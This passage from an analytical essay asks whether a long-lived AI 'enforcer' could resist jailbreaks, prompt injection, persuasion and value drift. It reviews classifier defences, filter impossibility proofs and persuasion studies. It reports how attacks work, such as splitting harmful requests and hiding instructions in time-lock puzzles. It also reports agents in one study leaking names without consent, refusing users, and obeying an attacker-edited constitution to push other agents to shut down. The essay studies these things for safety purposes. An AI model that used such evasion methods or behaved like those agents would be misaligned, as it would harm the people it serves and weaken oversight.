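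Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a later week-long public demonstration in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past the filters, roughly two years of full-time work for one person. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions during the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic made this demonstration easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether their answers were detailed enough, and the company left the filters unchanged all week so that people could study them. Normally, the company could investigate users who kept setting off the filters and update the filters when it found a weakness. An enforcer could do both, but its opponents might find a weakness and save it until they needed it.

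*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that later testers found attackers exploiting a gap in the earlier system. The filter that read the answer had no access to the question, so a disguised answer could look innocent. The successor has a filter that reads both together. To save money, a very cheap check on the model's internal activity screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to this larger filter, and the final decision combines both scores. The check and the larger filter work better together than two separate filters, which tend to make more similar mistakes.

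Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its new system needs roughly 1% more computing and refused 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found no universal jailbreak and only one high-risk jailbreak, meaning one that answered more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

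The savings are clear, but the evidence that the new filters are harder to break is weaker than it looks. The older system had 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would expect 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by luck. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. Experts outside the bounty programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, in which the bounty hunters had found none.

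The absence of universal jailbreaks would be less reassuring for an enforcer than for a chatbot. Someone who wants to build a chemical weapon needs many detailed and correct answers, so a trick that works on one question out of ten may not help much, but a plotter who wants an enforcer to release a prisoner needs only one success. In the test of the prototype, more than 30 reports got past the filters on the easiest question and four on the hardest, though some of these exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the filters.

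Jailbreaks also tend to make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of very hard science questions correctly, but only 32% and 49% under two jailbreaks that disguised the conversation. This loss of capability protects the public from chatbots that teach people to make weapons, because a less capable model gives worse instructions. It would protect an enforcer much less, because signing a release order takes no skill.

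### Letting the model think for longer

Developers can also make a model more resistant without changing its weights. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, think longer before answering. As thinking time grew, many kinds of attack succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. The researchers did no adversarial training for these tasks. They also found important exceptions where extra thinking did not help.

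This should suit an enforcer well. A chatbot has to answer in seconds, but an enforcer could spend a day considering a request to lift a ban on nerve gas. It could spend longer on the few decisions that matter most, such as whether to approve its own successor.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later confirmed in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that more reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust. But when attackers could see the model's reasoning as well as its answer, more reasoning made the model consistently easier to attack. An enforcer that published its full reasoning for citizens to check would therefore also help attackers. It could instead publish a short justification for each decision, but the public would then have to trust that this matched the real reasoning.

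Thinking longer may also help least against unfamiliar attacks, where models need the most help. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computing helps a model more when the attack resembles its training data. Models that are already robust, for example because of adversarial training, therefore gain more from it than weak ones. A reasoning model could spend hours on an unfamiliar kind of trick and still get it wrong.

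Go programs have the same limit. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the Go experiments, describes a test of the ring attack, a strategy that novices can learn to beat, against a version of KataGo that had already trained against rings. One version of the attack won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and it still won 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as many (65,536).

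### Whether growth favours the defender

The balance between attack and defence may change if AI models keep getting bigger. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) varied model size, the computing used for adversarial training and the computing used to search for attacks. Without safety training, bigger models were not reliably safer. With adversarial training, they learned from fewer examples and often coped better with kinds of attack they had not trained on, though each gain took more computing.

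At the sizes in these experiments, attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computing. A defender who doubled its computing forced the attacker to use more, but less than twice as much. If the attacker needed 1.5 times as much after each doubling, then after ten doublings the defender would be using 1,024 times as much computing as at the start, and the attacker only about 58 times as much.

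But the attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough model after adversarial training would take more resources than defending it. This was an extrapolation from the models available in 2024. Newer results don't settle whether it holds, because companies have also invested more in safeguards since then.

An enforcer might not need that trend to hold. In the most extreme lock-in scenarios, it would control most of the world's computers, so it could use a thousand times as much computing power as a group of rebels. It would be in a much weaker position if it faced a rival power with comparable resources or had to share the world with many other AIs.

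### Who does the repairs?

Attacks on the most heavily defended systems now take far more effort than they used to, but no developer has shown that a defence can stay secure without further repair. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* still pays people to look for universal jailbreaks in its deployed systems, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't think it has found them all.

An enforcer meant to last for centuries would therefore probably need maintenance throughout, which conflicts with locking it in. If its founders prevented retraining, it would face each new generation of attackers with its original defences. If they allowed retraining, whoever controlled the retraining could change the enforcer's values under the pretext of fixing a weakness, and even honest repairs could change them by accident.

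The enforcer could also look for its own weaknesses by attacking copies of itself and training on the results. Anthropic already uses language models to generate jailbreaks for training its filters. But the Go arms race worked this way too, and after nine rounds outsiders still found attacks it had missed. A manipulated enforcer might approve a repair that made it easier to manipulate again.

One compromise would be to seal the main model, which holds the values, and let engineers keep updating the filters around it. Today's evidence suggests this could work reasonably well, since most of the protection against jailbreaks already comes from the filters. But the engineers would then decide what the enforcer gets to read. If they wanted to stage a coup, they could update the filters to block every report of it, without having to change the enforcer's values or argue with it.

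## Is complete resistance possible in principle?

Testers can show that a model resists the attacks they tried, but not that it would resist every attack anyone will ever try. Some researchers have therefore looked for proofs. Most of their theorems are discouraging, though several might not apply to an enforcer. Many also prove only that a successful attack exists, not that anyone could find it.

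Suppose an enforcer frees a prisoner only when it receives a secret code of 128 random bits. A message that frees the prisoner exists, but a plotter who tried a trillion codes a second would need about five billion billion years, on average, to guess it. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) examines whether networks are surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it. If each layer is surjective, the whole network is too, so researchers can check the layers one at a time. But surjectivity alone doesn't give an attacker a way to find the input, or guarantee that the input corresponds to anything a person could type.

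### Drawing out bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that if a model keeps any tendency to behave badly, however slight, some prompt will bring it out, and longer prompts make it likelier. They treat the model as a mixture of two components:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $P$ gives the probability of every text the model could write. $P_-$ is a badly behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Training can make $\alpha$ tiny, but a prompt changes the weights, because the model continues a text in the manner of whichever component was more likely to have written it.

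Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million, and each sentence of an attacker's prompt is a hundred times more likely to come from the bad component than from the good one. The odds of bad behaviour start at about a million to one against, and each sentence multiplies them by a hundred. They are even after three sentences and 10,000 to one in favour after five. If the developers made the bad component a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only one or two more sentences.

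In general, it is enough for the prompt to have this many sentences:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

$\beta$ measures how strongly each sentence points to the bad component. In the example it is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. Behaviour is scored from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and $\epsilon$ is the largest gap allowed between the model's score and the bad component's. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the formula gives 4.3, so five sentences would be enough.

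Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. They trained a copy to show an unwanted trait, had the copy write prompts, and gave these to the original. The original took on the trait after about three sentences, roughly as they had predicted. The traits were fairly mild, and Llama 2 is far weaker than today's models, but the experiment shows that an attacker can sometimes build the prompt as well as prove it exists. The work was easier because anyone can download and retrain Llama 2, whereas an enforcer's opponents would first have to steal a copy of the enforcer.

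The theorem also requires more than a non-zero chance of a bad output: the model's bad component must stay bad whatever the prompt, and further text must keep distinguishing it from the good component. A villain that the model can play would meet these conditions, but a one-in-a-billion random error might not, because there may be no sentence that makes it more likely.

An enforcer's founders might try to remove the bad component. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that today's usual training doesn't do this, because it makes harmful outputs less likely but still possible. They put filters with increasing computing budgets around a range of models, and the rate of harmful answers fell, then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence that the rate can never reach zero, because they identified harmful answers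 mainly by keywords, which can also appear in refusals.

The founders could instead limit how much anyone may send. Wolf and colleagues point out that their method needs a longer prompt when the model is better trained, so a length limit might in theory protect the model. But their formula gives a length that is enough for an attack, and it doesn't rule out shorter attacks. An enforcer that accepted only two sentences at a time might fall outside the theorem without being safe, and an enforcer that governs has to read long reports anyway. Opening each session with a long statement of the constitution would increase the length that guarantees a successful attack in proportion to the statement, but a long enough prompt would still overcome it.

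### Filters weaker than the model

Most of the protection against jailbreaks now comes from filters, so it matters whether a filter could ever catch everything. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, a prompt filter can't tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. Using more computers at once doesn't reveal the message sooner.

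In the original version of these puzzles, from 1996, the solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If the solver starts with 2 and divides by 33, ten squarings give the remainders 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can skip most of this. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and the remainders repeat whenever the power grows by (3−1) × (11−1) = 20. Since 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, the answer is 2⁴, or 16. With a divisor hundreds of digits long, only the puzzle's maker has this shortcut.

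The attacker locks a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as ordinary text. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the text from harmless text. The model has more time, so it solves the puzzle and follows the instruction.

This proves that such a model could exist, but not that any real model works this way. Ball and colleagues designed their model to look for hidden puzzles. They admit that its behaviour may seem contrived, but argue that weaknesses that look artificial to cryptographers have often turned into real ones. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

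The theorem doesn't cover a filter as strong as the model, because such a filter could solve any puzzle the model can. Ball and colleagues see little point in one, since its developers would have to make it trustworthy too, and could then use it instead of the model. This objection is weaker for an enforcer. Its founders could have a second, equally strong AI review every request to lift a ban, and they would want both AIs to agree because neither is perfectly reliable. The theorem also doesn't cover filters with full access to the model's internals. Anthropic's newer filters already use some information from inside the model.

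Ball and colleagues also prove theorems about stronger filters, but under more unusual conditions. In two of them, the model cooperates with the attacker by decoding messages that the filter can't read. This could happen to an enforcer if someone planted a secret key during its training. In another, the filter reads the model's answers and may run for longer than the model did. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates this theorem and makes clear that the proof constructs the definition of harm as well as the model. Ball and colleagues note that the filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. An enforcer could easily recognise an order to release a prisoner, but it might not recognise that a 400-page trade plan would let a rival province build an army in twenty years.

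All of these theorems assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. A quantum computer could break the 1996 puzzles, though researchers have since built others that they hope it could not. Nobody can promise that such assumptions will hold for centuries. If they failed, these obstacles to filtering would disappear, but an enforcer might also be unable to rely on the cryptography it uses to check who is giving it orders.

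### Harm assembled from harmless parts

A filter that judged every answer correctly could still fail if the harm came from combining answers. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes how someone might obtain ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, by asking for its parts in separate conversations. Each part has innocent uses, and the filter never sees them together. Glukhov and colleagues accept that this isn't always practical, because the attacker must already know how the parts fit together.

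An enforcer's opponents might well know how to split a plot into requests that each look harmless. A plotter could ask one copy of the enforcer to close a road near a barracks, another to change the guards' hours, and a third to approve a fuel delivery. The enforcer could make this harder by keeping a shared record of every request, unlike a filter that sees only one chatbot conversation at a time. But the plotter could spread the requests over years and among people with no visible connection.

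Glukhov and colleagues also prove that a filter can't reliably judge the meaning of an answer if the model can encode its answers and the user can decode them. Any permitted sentence could then encode a forbidden one, so a consistent filter would have to allow everything or nothing. Even a system with only two permitted answers could reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time, with "yes" for 1 and "no" for 0, so a 128-bit secret would take 128 answers.

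These results assume that the model will follow the user's instructions for encoding its answers. They also concern extracting information, which matters more for a chatbot than for an enforcer. People who get a forbidden text out of an enforcer haven't changed how it acts, unless the text is something like the code that frees a prisoner.

### When refusing is enough

Much of the pessimism comes from asking a defence to stop every harmful request and let every harmless one through. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that if a model can produce any text, a perfect guard exists only if the rule it enforces is decidable, meaning that some procedure can always work out in a finite time whether a text breaks the rule. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but no procedure can work out, for programs in general, whether a program will ever take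 a harmful action. Any guard that stops everything an undecidable rule forbids must also stop infinitely many harmless texts.

An enforcer that refuses everything is perfectly safe by this standard, so the theorem doesn't rule out safety for one that can refuse anything doubtful without losing too much.

The theorem also doesn't apply when texts have a maximum length, as all real ones do. There are then only finitely many texts, so a complete list of the forbidden ones is a perfect guard. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces can write 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of a thousand pieces each, so nobody could write out the list. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable rule, no single method produces a perfect guard for every length, so a perfect guard may be impossible to find even though it exists.

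Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a similar trade-off for defences that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. Suppose prompts lie on a scale from 0 to 10, becoming steadily more dangerous, and only those below 5 are safe. The defence must leave safe prompts unchanged, including those at 4.9, 4.99 and 4.999. If similar prompts must also get similar rewrites, the prompt at 5 has to stay unchanged too, even though it isn't safe. If the danger also rises steeply enough past 5, some prompts above 5 remain unsafe after rewriting.

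This result doesn't apply to defences that refuse unsafe prompts, because refusal breaks the condition about similar prompts. The prompt at 4.999 goes through, and the prompt at 5 gets the same refusal as every other unsafe one. Bhatt and colleagues name hard blocklists, output filters and systems that reject prompts among the defences their theorems don't cover.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gives an informal argument that fits an enforcer's situation more closely. An attacker can always make a claim that would justify the action if it were true, such as that a judge has ordered a prisoner's release. An agent that can't verify such claims must accept some false ones or reject some true ones. Rejecting them all is safe by Amer and colleagues' definitions, but not for an enforcer that also has to act on true reports of a coup.

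A low error rate on ordinary requests doesn't solve this, because attackers choose the requests that the guard gets wrong. Amer and colleagues' lower bound on the average harm per request is the chance that a request comes from an attacker, times the chance that the attacker succeeds, times the harm done by each success. If one request in ten thousand comes from an attacker, half of these succeed, and each success kills a thousand people, the system causes on average at least one death for every twenty requests, however well it handles everyone else's.

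### Proofs that favour the defender

Some researchers have proved that a system will behave well on every input within a certain distance of a given one. This is called certified robustness. Adversarial training can miss the most harmful small change, but the proof covers every change within the certified distance.

The first formal certificate against jailbreaks was for a method called SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and goes with the majority result. If an attack fails on 90% of such altered copies, it succeeds against a vote of 11 copies only about three times in 10,000. But if it fails on only 40% of them, it succeeds about three times in four, which is worse than using a single altered copy.

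The certificate therefore depends on how easily changed characters spoil an attack. The formal proof in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice, and instead assumes that such attacks usually fail. Even that may be too hopeful for attacks written in ordinary language, since a persuasive argument is still persuasive with a few typos.

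Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, went further by training the model to cope with damaged prompts. On Llama 3, their method cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% while keeping most of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. They also prove that the model resists every variant of a prompt within a certain number of changes. But a completely new prompt falls outside that range, and an enforcer would face new prompts for centuries.

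Other proofs let the attacker write anything but restrict what the system can do. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on particular actions, even when nobody can predict from a program's text whether it will attempt them. The monitor needs a list of the banned actions and must be able to see and stop each action before it happens. If the enforcer's software has no command to open the valves of a nerve-gas store, no jailbreak, lie or argument can make it issue one.

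Glukhov and colleagues describe a strict version of this for language models, in which the model may respond only with templates its designers have approved. One template might announce a meeting, with blanks for the date and time. If the inputs are templates too, and the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the designers could replace it with a table of questions and answers and check every entry. They admit that such a table would be far less useful than a language model.

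Developers can give an AI agent some of this protection and still let it handle open-ended work. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) designed a programming language for agents that labels data by how far the agent should trust it and carries the labels through every step. They proved that untrusted data can't change the agent's trusted results, and checked the proofs by computer. One version of the result holds even if the attacker writes all the untrusted data. The proofs don't guarantee that the agent finishes its task, so an attacker might still stall it, which could be enough for someone planning a coup.

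*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that a simple rule stops injections that trigger a single tool call on a schedule fixed in advance, however the model behaves. Under this rule, an agent that has read anything untrusted permanently loses the tools that an injected instruction could misuse. The guarantee doesn't cover a model that inspects a secret to decide when to obey, or an agent whose plan comes from an untrusted source.

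An enforcer that followed this rule could not read a petition and then sign a pardon in the same session. One copy would have to read the petition and send another copy a very short message, such as "eligible" or "not eligible". Hidden instructions in the petition couldn't reach the copy that signs, but a convincing lie could still lead the first copy to send the wrong message.

Narrow designs like these can enforce only rules that someone can turn into a list of actions or a chain of trusted sources. They can enforce "Never open these valves" but not "Protect liberty," because the same order to arrest someone might protect liberty or destroy it, and a monitor that sees only the order can't distinguish the two cases. To decide, the enforcer would have to weigh evidence and consider arguments, and none of these proofs guarantees that it would do so correctly.

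## Can an AI be argued, deceived or worn down?

If an enforcer weighs evidence and arguments, its opponents can try to persuade it. Researchers have tested today's models with the persuasion techniques people use on each other, with long conversations and with sustained pressure. Most models gave in too often for an enforcer, though some resisted much better than others.

### Praise, authority and small favours

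Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven techniques for influencing people on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, a member of the team, had described these techniques in earlier work. They include praise, the backing of an expert, an appeal to shared identity, and a small request that leads up to a larger one. The researchers asked the models to help make six regulated drugs. For each technique, they wrote one prompt that used it and a similar prompt that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, drug, technique and kind of prompt, 126,000 in total.

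The models complied 35.3% of the time without persuasion and 51.3% of the time with it. Both figures include partial answers, such as a list of chemicals without the quantities. All seven techniques raised compliance on all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Making a smaller, related request first had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. Praise raised it only from 19% to 26%. But the wording of each prompt mattered a lot, so the researchers warn against ranking the techniques.

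The effect was much larger in the group's earlier study. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0% on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering. The drop from 39 points to 16 is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because the earlier study also used an easier request, insulting the user.

The newer models' reactions are better evidence of progress. They sometimes identified the technique while reasoning, and Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*) that compliance then plummeted. The researchers had to make their appeals subtler to get an effect. The models' resistance therefore depended partly on noticing the technique, and a more skilful persuader could hide it better. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that he would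 be surprised if the problem ever went away completely.

This experiment probably overstates how easily someone could persuade an enforcer to break a firm rule. The researchers chose drugs that the models neither always refused nor always helped with, so they measured persuasion where the models' answers already varied. An enforcer's answers about nerve gas might never vary. The researchers also used the smaller, cheaper models that each company sells.

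Still, the techniques gave the models no good reason to comply. Explaining how to make a drug doesn't become safer when a famous chemist is interested in it. Meincke and Shapiro also found that a model was more likely to comply if they said a survey of people favoured it, but citing a survey of AIs made no difference. They suspect that models pick up these habits from the human text they learn from, and from human raters who reward polite and cooperative answers. An enforcer trained in the same way would probably pick up some of them too.

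### Asking again

Most attackers don't stop at the first refusal. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that Cisco, which sells security products, attacked 15 leading models with single messages and then with conversations in which the attackers could adapt. The success rate over conversations ranged from about 8% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. Switching reasoning on roughly halved Grok's rate. Between single messages and conversations, the rate rose from a few per cent to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from a few per cent to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's models.

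More attempts alone could explain much of this. If each message had an independent 4% chance of working, five messages would succeed about 18% of the time, even if the model never became easier to persuade. At 18% per message, five would succeed 63% of the time. This is only a rough check, because Cisco used different attacks in the two tests. Repetition can't explain Amazon's results, though, since all three of its models resisted conversations better than single messages.

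When attacked with single messages, the models failed most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. These failures are much less serious than handing over an army, and developers may have spent little effort on preventing them. Cisco also attacked the models without all the filters that companies usually put around them.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe pressure that seemed to wear an AI down. They gave six AI agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own computers, and asked twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One agent, Ash, which ran on the model Kimi K2.5, had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained.

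Ash apologised and offered to remove the name, but the researcher rejected this and every later concession. Ash deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, showed what it had removed, and eventually agreed to leave the chat server. It then refused to help other users. It also said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but then answered the next person who wrote to it.

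Shapira and colleagues think this worked because Ash really had done something wrong. They suspect its training to be helpful and to respond to distress left it unable to tell when it had made enough amends. An enforcer that governs for centuries will make real mistakes, and its opponents could use them in the same way. A city whose people it had wrongly imprisoned might fairly demand their release, then compensation, then an end to the surveillance that led to the arrests, and then an army of its own.

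Ash did refuse to erase its whole memory file, even when another agent argued that this wouldn't be the same as dying. Its owner then ended the episode with one message telling it to stay on the server. An enforcer might have no owner who could intervene like this, and if it had one, attackers would try to impersonate or replace the owner.

Another researcher, who wasn't Ash's owner, manipulated it without wearing it down. The researcher suggested that they write a constitution for the server together, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which Ash had to behave in certain ways. Ash followed the constitution without checking who was writing it. It tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server, and sent the constitution to other agents without anyone asking it to.

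These are single episodes from an exploratory study, so they show what can happen but not how often. The agents also resisted several attacks, including more than 14 attempts to get past one agent's restrictions with fake commands or role play.

### Changing a model's views without attacking it

A model's views can shift even when nobody is trying to get it to break a rule. Geng and colleagues also had one model try to persuade another over ten rounds. When the persuader relied on facts, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and contested safety requests, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed 27.2%. Stated positions changed mostly in the first few rounds, but the models' choices of action kept shifting as the conversation went on.

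Some of these changes may have been improvements. Claude often refused the safety requests, and its refusals tended to convince the other model that the requests were harmful. An enforcer's overseers couldn't tell from the size of a shift alone whether someone had corrupted the enforcer or given it good advice.

Geng and colleagues also had models read up to 80,000 words of political writing at a time, without asking them to agree with it. Grok 4 then changed 27.2% of its answers to political survey questions, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The models tended to move towards the politics of the text. Hiding up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question didn't consistently make the shifts smaller, so filtering every openly persuasive sentence out of an enforcer's reading might achieve little. The researchers measured the shifts straight after the reading, so they don't know how long such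 changes last.

### Persuaders who are better than people

The people and models in these experiments were probably much weaker persuaders than those an enforcer would face after a century. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive AI already is. In their main experiments, people rated their agreement with a political policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a human or an AI.

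The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, researched them for about eight hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they didn't become significantly more persuasive. In another test, the AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

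The AI seems to have won by providing more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the practised debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

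Those listeners were people, and an AI might cope better. An AI enforcer could read 300 words as quickly as 50 and check each claim against its records. It could also copy the researchers' restriction and accept only short, slow submissions from anyone arguing for a change in the rules, though it would still need long reports on other subjects.

An enforcer might also recover from persuasion less easily than people do. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their subjects again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an enforcer that had saved its new conclusion as a precedent could keep it for centuries.

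The engineers who maintain the enforcer would be as open to persuasion as anyone else. If they could still update its filters, an AI might find it easier to persuade them than to persuade the enforcer.

### Why wanting to resist isn't enough

An enforcer might have a strong reason to resist all this. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that almost any AI with goals would try to stop others from changing them. He imagined an arsonist altering a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The agent would want to prevent this, because its future self would destroy the books it now loves. Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he called this tendency goal-content integrity. He expects agents with very different final goals to share it, because they can usually achieve more of what they want now if they still want it later.

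Both writers allow exceptions, such as an agent that has preferences about its own goals. An enforcer whose founders wanted its constitution to evolve might be another exception.

Even an enforcer that fully wanted to keep its values would need to notice when someone was attacking them. If it mistakes the nerve-gas plant for a pesticide factory, its desire to uphold the ban can't help, because it doesn't think anyone is breaking it.

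An attacker can also present a change of values as a better understanding of the old ones. Suppose lawyers persuade the enforcer that "liberty" in its constitution always meant the liberty of property owners. It would then believe that it was returning to its original values, and the drive to preserve its values that Omohundro and Bostrom describe would lead it to defend the new interpretation against anyone who tried to correct it.

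Suspicion has drawbacks too, as Shapira and colleagues found when a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira. The researcher claimed to be their real owner and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and chat accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe this, but they confirmed their view by messaging the chat account that the impostor had supposedly stolen. When the researcher offered other forms of proof, Doug replied, "If I accept those, I'm letting you define what counts as proof." Doug's reasoning was good, but an owner who really had lost his accounts would have had no way to regain control.

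### Open or closed?

An enforcer faces the same difficulty with almost everything it learns. It has to change its mind when it sees good evidence, or it will misjudge a world that no longer resembles the one its founders knew, but its opponents can then manufacture evidence that looks good.

Suppose the constitution says that no general may command more than half the country's soldiers. Fifty years later, drones do most of the fighting, and one general controls all of them but has few soldiers. Honest citizens argue that the enforcer should count the drones. If it won't listen to arguments about what the rule means, it will allow the coup the rule was meant to prevent. But if it does listen, the general's lawyers can argue that drones are just equipment, as rifles have always been.

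Refusing to listen can look more reasonable than it is. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a puzzle about this in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman discussed it in his book *Thought* (1973). The reasoning goes like this:

1. You know that something is true, for example that a certain plant makes pesticide.
2. Any evidence against a truth is misleading, so any evidence that the plant makes nerve gas must be misleading.
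3. You should ignore evidence that you know is misleading.
4. So you should ignore any evidence you ever come across that the plant makes nerve gas.

Almost nobody accepts the conclusion, but it's hard to say which step is wrong. Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. You may know today that the plant makes pesticide, but if an inspector finds nerve gas there tomorrow, you will no longer know it or have grounds for dismissing the inspector.

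Kripke thought a policy of ignoring evidence could sometimes be sensible. He hadn't read much in defence of astrology, for example, and didn't feel he should. An enforcer could decide in advance to ignore evidence on certain subjects, and this would work well if its beliefs were correct and the facts never changed.

But an enforcer can be as confident in false beliefs as in true ones. A true belief can also become false, since the plant may make pesticide this year and nerve gas the next. A dogmatic enforcer would protect whichever belief it adopted first, so it would not correct a false belief that an attacker gave it early on.

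Dogmatism makes more sense about actions than about beliefs. An enforcer could follow a rule never to open the valves of a nerve-gas store and still listen to any argument for opening them. It could even come to believe that opening them would be right this time, and still not do it. The drawback is that this belief would sometimes be correct, and the enforcer would keep the valves closed anyway.

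Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends a milder policy in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He describes finding a fringe theory of ancient history convincing, then finding its critics convincing too, and going back and forth until he realised that he couldn't tell good arguments on the subject from bad ones. If he would have found an argument convincing whether or not its conclusion was true, being convinced was no evidence that the conclusion was true. He concluded that most people in this position should stick with the conventional view.

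Probability theory supports him. When an argument convinces you, your odds should change like this:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{you are convinced} \mid \text{the claim is true})}{P(\text{you are convinced} \mid \text{the claim is false})}$$

An enforcer could have a better measurement of this fraction than a person can, because its founders could give thousands of copies the best available arguments for claims the founders knew to be true or false. Suppose the copies were convinced by 90% of the arguments for true claims and 30% of the arguments for false ones. The fraction would be 3. If the enforcer started with odds of one to a thousand that a general had good reason to suspend elections, a convincing argument should raise them only to three to a thousand, so the enforcer could find the argument excellent and still not act on it.

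The measurement would go out of date, though. If better persuaders raised the second figure to 90%, the fraction would be 1 and arguments should no longer move the enforcer at all, so it would have to keep testing itself against the best persuaders of the day. The tests would also be limited to questions whose answers somebody already knew, while the enforcer's hardest decisions might be about unsettled questions.

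The policy also depends on other people examining strange arguments. Alexander can safely ignore odd theories of history because historians study them, and he is glad that some people take such arguments seriously. An enforcer with the final say over its constitution would have no comparable experts to defer to. If it always kept the conventional view and its citizens had to obey that view, nobody would correct the founders' mistakes.

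An enforcer could do better by treating facts and arguments differently. It could accept surprising facts when they came through channels the interested party didn't control, such as the enforcer's own inspectors. It could be much more suspicious of clever arguments, particularly when the person making them would benefit. Inspectors would have exposed the nerve-gas plant, but they couldn't settle whether a drone counts as a soldier.

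### When the world no longer fits the rules

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc describes an extreme version of the drone problem. An AI's goals refer to things in its model of the world. If it adopts a better model that lacks those things, it can no longer tell what its goals require, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

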